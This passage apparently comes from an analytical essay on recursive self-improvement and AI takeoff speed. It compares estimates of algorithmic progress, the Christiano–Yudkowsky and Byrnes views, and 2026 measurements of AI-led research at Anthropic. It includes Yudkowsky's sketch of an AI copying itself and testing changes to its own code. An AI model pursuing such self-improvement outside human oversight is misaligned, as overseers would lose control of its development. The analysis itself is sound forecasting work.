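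If only the 30% a year counted as software progress, the estimate of $r$ from OpenAI's figures would fall from 0.96 to 0.23. That is too pessimistic as a general estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts both better data and better algorithms as software progress, and AI researchers could probably produce some of the better data. Ho and Whitfill nevertheless say that a large role for data quality would be a reason to think an explosion less likely, and they propose experiments to measure that role.

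Other figures suggest much faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. But the speed of catching up is a poor guide to how fast a research loop could advance the frontier. Developers who are behind can imitate better models, as those who copied DeepSeek-R1 did, while the developer of the best model has none to imitate.

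DeepSeek-V3 shows why the question is hard to settle. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Better algorithms clearly helped a company that was short of compute. Yet Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the most effective of those algorithms work best at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* holds that this dependence allows a plausible argument for or against a software explosion. If the number of chips is fixed, researchers can't train at larger scales, but they might still have years of improvements to find at the largest scale they can already reach.

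### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the approach to superintelligence

The feedback model describes progress after AI systems can do all the research. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what the world will look like before then. In part of this argument, Yudkowsky answers Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be fast, since it means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years. He reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy. Developers try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise fairly steadily. In research, AI systems would first save people some time,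 then do larger pieces of work, and only later run whole projects.

The human brain is an apparent counterexample to gradual progress, since it resembles a chimpanzee's but has had a far greater effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful. AI developers do want useful systems, so he argues that they shouldn't leave such a large gain undiscovered until the last step.

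Yudkowsky answers that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. AlphaGo contained few new ideas but broke the trend of progress in Go programs. He also cites humans as evidence that a small design change can produce many abilities at once, regardless of what evolution was selecting for.

Yudkowsky thinks self-improvement adds to the gap. An AI might be able to read its own source code, copy itself and test changes on the copies, which people can't do. As one possible path among many, he describes a laboratory whose AI first helps to build smaller systems. The developers then apply the next version to itself, get a much better one, and give that one ten times the computing power. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effect on output small until very late, so there might be no warning in economic statistics.

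His argument fits language models less well than other kinds of AI. Reading the code that trains a language model doesn't reveal how its billions of learned parameters work. The model would improve the training method, and then a successor would have to be trained, as in the loop above, so each round takes time and compute. Yudkowsky accepts that gradient descent on large transformers follows a somewhat more gradual path, because it memorises many shallow patterns across many subjects. He says MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by online reinforcement learning, is different.

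The record since 2021 mostly supports Christiano's view on this narrower point. Language models became useful for programming well before they could run research projects, and the Epoch index has risen in modest steps. This record is weaker evidence about what happens once AI systems do most of the research, a situation neither writer had seen.

### Byrnes's two speeds

Byrnes expects slow progress from imitation and very fast progress from another approach. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models owe their power almost entirely to imitating human text. Imitation gave them strong abilities quickly, but it has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and it is unclear how they could go far beyond that. He expects them to remain useful tools for researchers, like a programming library or a search engine.

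He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that would learn more like a human brain, and would have to figure out how the world works instead of absorbing human conclusions. He gives the example of children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained only on ungrammatical text would not start to write grammatically.

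For an AI of this kind, most of the difficulty would come before it seemed useful. It would have to acquire human-level knowledge for itself, so by the time it could do impressive work that language models can't, it would already have a general ability to figure things out. More training could then make it much more capable than people, much as AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled to superhuman play. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive system to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time. He thinks the training might need only one gaming graphics card's worth of computing power, spread over many machines if developers wanted it to finish in a couple of weeks.

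*AI 2027* also predicts that the world will change radically within months, but its scenario starts from today's language models and includes millions of person-years of research over the same range. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, AI in this scenario is hard to improve and gets harder, but the effort from AI researchers grows even faster. Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI would be easy to improve, so it could take off without any increase in effort. He thinks recursive self-improvement might shorten the last part of the takeoff but, unlike Yudkowsky, considers it unimportant, because an AI that does excellent research has already passed the critical stage.

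The human brain does show that a much more efficient learning method is possible, and Byrnes admits that his numbers are guesses. The weakest step in his argument is the claim that partial versions of this method would look unimpressive. Evolution built the brain through small changes that each had to be useful, so an AI with only some of the brain's methods might be useful too. Developers could run an inefficient early version in the data centres they built for language models, or combine it with imitation to get results sooner. Either would give the world a warning and spread the takeoff over a longer period. Byrnes challenges people who hold this view to name the obstacle that would keep such a system impressive but not superhuman through hundreds of person-years of work. Inefficiency could be one such obstacle, if early versions needed a thousand times as much compute as a brain and researchers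 took years to reduce that requirement.

If Byrnes is right, imitation-trained systems could still contribute to a fast takeoff by helping to discover an algorithm that replaces imitation. He doubts that language models will make that discovery by themselves. But on his account, a loop of imitators could be dangerous or important without becoming superintelligent, because it would only have to find the right algorithm once.

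### What happened in 2026

Developers have begun to measure how much of their own research is done by AI systems. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by the company's own models, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

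AI systems can do a large share of research work and still speed it up only modestly. If they did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research would take 74% as long, making it only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI systems would have to do half the work instantly. They can also help with projects that people lead, which may be why METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is higher than the 1.35 in this simple calculation.

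The remaining work may be the hardest to automate, since models still do poorly on tasks that require judgement, such as designing AI evaluations. If people still have to choose good experiments, their time will limit the pace of research, however quickly AI systems write code.

These measurements also don't show whether $r$ is above 1, because a loop that will soon slow down could still double the pace once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says that signs of AI speeding up AI research have emerged over the past year, but that AI has long been part of feedback loops. The paper counts acceleration as self-sustaining only if progress speeds up without growth in human labour or computing power. Developers were still adding both in 2026, so the observed speed-up can't test this condition directly.

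The systems doing this research were trained with online reinforcement learning as well as imitation. The reinforcement learning probably helps, since the small reasoning model o3-mini beat the much larger GPT-4.5 at repairing software. A model trained only on human text would therefore probably lead a smaller share of the research than Claude does.

A model could acquire much of the missing skill without rewards in its own training, by imitating a reasoning model. The 2026 evidence applies fairly well to a loop that starts with such a distilled model, but poorly to one that has never used reinforcement learning at any stage. It also can't show whether either loop would keep producing better researchers once there was no stronger model to copy.

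Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each group makes, which would show how much a shortage of chips slows research. A developer could run the same test with AI models in place of people, using three groups: models trained only on human text, distilled models, and models trained with online reinforcement learning. If the first group's improvements stopped while the third group's continued on the same chips, the training method would be limiting the loop.
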